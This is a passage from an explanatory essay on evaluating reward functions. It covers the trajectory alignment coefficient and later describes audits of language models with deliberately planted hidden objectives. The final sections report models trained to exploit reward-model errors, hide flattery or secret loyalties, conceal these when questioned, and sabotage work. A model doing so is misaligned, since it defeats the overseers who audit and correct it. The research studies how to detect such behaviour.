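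Now suppose the reward is 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for anything else. The risky drive has an expected return of 0.9, while staying parked and crashing both have a return of 0. The reward and the person now agree on four pairs and disagree on one, and one pair is tied under the reward. The coefficient is 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. They showed eleven reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of reward functions for a grid world in which an agent has to keep itself fed, along with a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert. With only this information, the practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, they did so 93% of the time, and they rated the task as less demanding.

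The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, which also determined which policies were better, so the coefficient contained good information about the right answer. The study shows that people can use such a score, but it does not show that rankings from real experts would be as helpful.

A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used preferences from a person, one of the researchers. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander to match those preferences. Agents trained on the final rewards touched the landing pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. Both averages have standard errors of about 20 percentage points. The group that did not see the coefficient had only five people, and its figures are consistent with one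 person's reward always working and the other four never working.

### Using the coefficient in place of training

Computing the coefficient doesn't require training a policy, so Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used it as their main test in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Their method learns rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic from preferences between imagined trajectories. They scored each learned reward by comparing its ranking of 500 simulated trajectories with the true reward's ranking.

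They don't train policies because training in these simulators takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal policy for such long, complex tasks is impractical. They also point out that a policy's performance shows only how well the reward identifies the best behaviour, while the coefficient covers all the trajectories.

In one of the insulin tasks, a language model scored 0.27 when it wrote a reward directly from a realistic description of the goal. The new method scored 0.85 when a language model labelled preferences using the same description. These scores measure agreement with a known reward, so they don't show whether patients or doctors would agree.

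The coefficient can also be high despite an error that retraining would expose. Suppose one of the 500 trajectories is truly the worst, but the learned reward ranks it best. This puts 499 of the 124,750 pairs in the wrong order, and if all the others are right, the coefficient is still 0.992. An agent trained on that reward would try to repeat the worst trajectory. The 500 trajectories came from a policy at different stages of training on the true reward, so they may contain few examples of what an agent trained on a faulty reward would do.

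### Can we trust people's rankings?

People make mistakes when they rank behaviour, especially when two trajectories are similar. Random mistakes lower the coefficient but may not change which reward scores best. If people reverse 20% of their preferences at random, a perfect reward scores 0.6 on average, and a reward that would score 0.67 without the mistakes scores 0.4. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean a perfect reward with noisy labels or a flawed reward with accurate ones. Asking people about some pairs twice would help distinguish these cases.

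In the 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues prove a similar result for learning. They train rewards to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient and show that, in the limit where this matches the exact version, noisy labels lead to the same best reward as clean ones. The result requires people to be right more often than wrong about every pair, so it doesn't cover mistakes that most people make, such as misjudging a lander's speed from a video.

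The coefficient also depends on which trajectories people see. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200, but that world has only 16 squares. The trajectories in each pair should also have the same starting conditions, because otherwise harmless potential shaping can change the score.

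People may also rank behaviour in a way that doesn't reflect what they want. More rankings of the same kind won't correct this, and Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient could then mislead designers. In the 2026 study, rewards learned from several people's ratings of a simulated hopping robot produced policies that earned about 1,011, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the simulator's own reward. The learned rewards may have been poor, or the raters may have wanted something other than what the simulator rewards. Showing people the trained robot and asking whether it does what they had in mind would help to determine which explanation is right.

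### Searching for a planted objective

We can test inspection the same way we test goal recovery in a maze, by planting something for inspectors to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model. An objective is a goal that the model's behaviour consistently serves, including in new situations. The auditors had to describe the objective in words rather than recover a reward function.

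The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 errors in the reward models used to train chatbots, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to avoid revealing this when questioned. The finished model also exploited the other five errors and new ones described in its prompt. This is good evidence that the researchers had planted a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

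Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label, but the researchers later found that a simpler search of the data could have produced the same result.

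In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to reveal it. The auditor, another language model, could make ten guesses about each model.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse than the best tool, and one that tried to steer the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools revealed useful evidence that the auditor failed to use.

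### From planted to unplanted objectives

How the researchers planted a behaviour had a large effect on whether the auditor found it. Half of the models were trained on documents, and the best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on them. Its overall success rate of 58.0% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the other half, which were trained on example conversations to have the same 14 behaviours. A success rate on planted behaviours therefore can't be applied directly to an objective that emerged in ordinary training.

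Marks and colleagues also note that the objective in their own game may have been unrealistically easy to find, because it depended on facts stated outright in a small part of the training data. An unplanted objective could come from small influences spread across millions of examples. On the other hand, they trained their model to hide its objective, and a model with an unplanted objective may not hide it. Anthropic, the company behind the original game, has since run another with three models that it trained to sabotage its work but not to evade detection.

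Inspectors can also find faults that nobody planted. Michaud and colleagues were surprised to find that the Seaquest reward depended on the score display. They confirmed this by hiding the display, which tested the claim directly and so required no planted answer.

Failing to find a hidden objective is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden objective, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 58% of such objectives, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 30%. If it detects only 31%, the chance is still about 41%. Nobody knows which detection rate applies to objectives that weren't deliberately planted.
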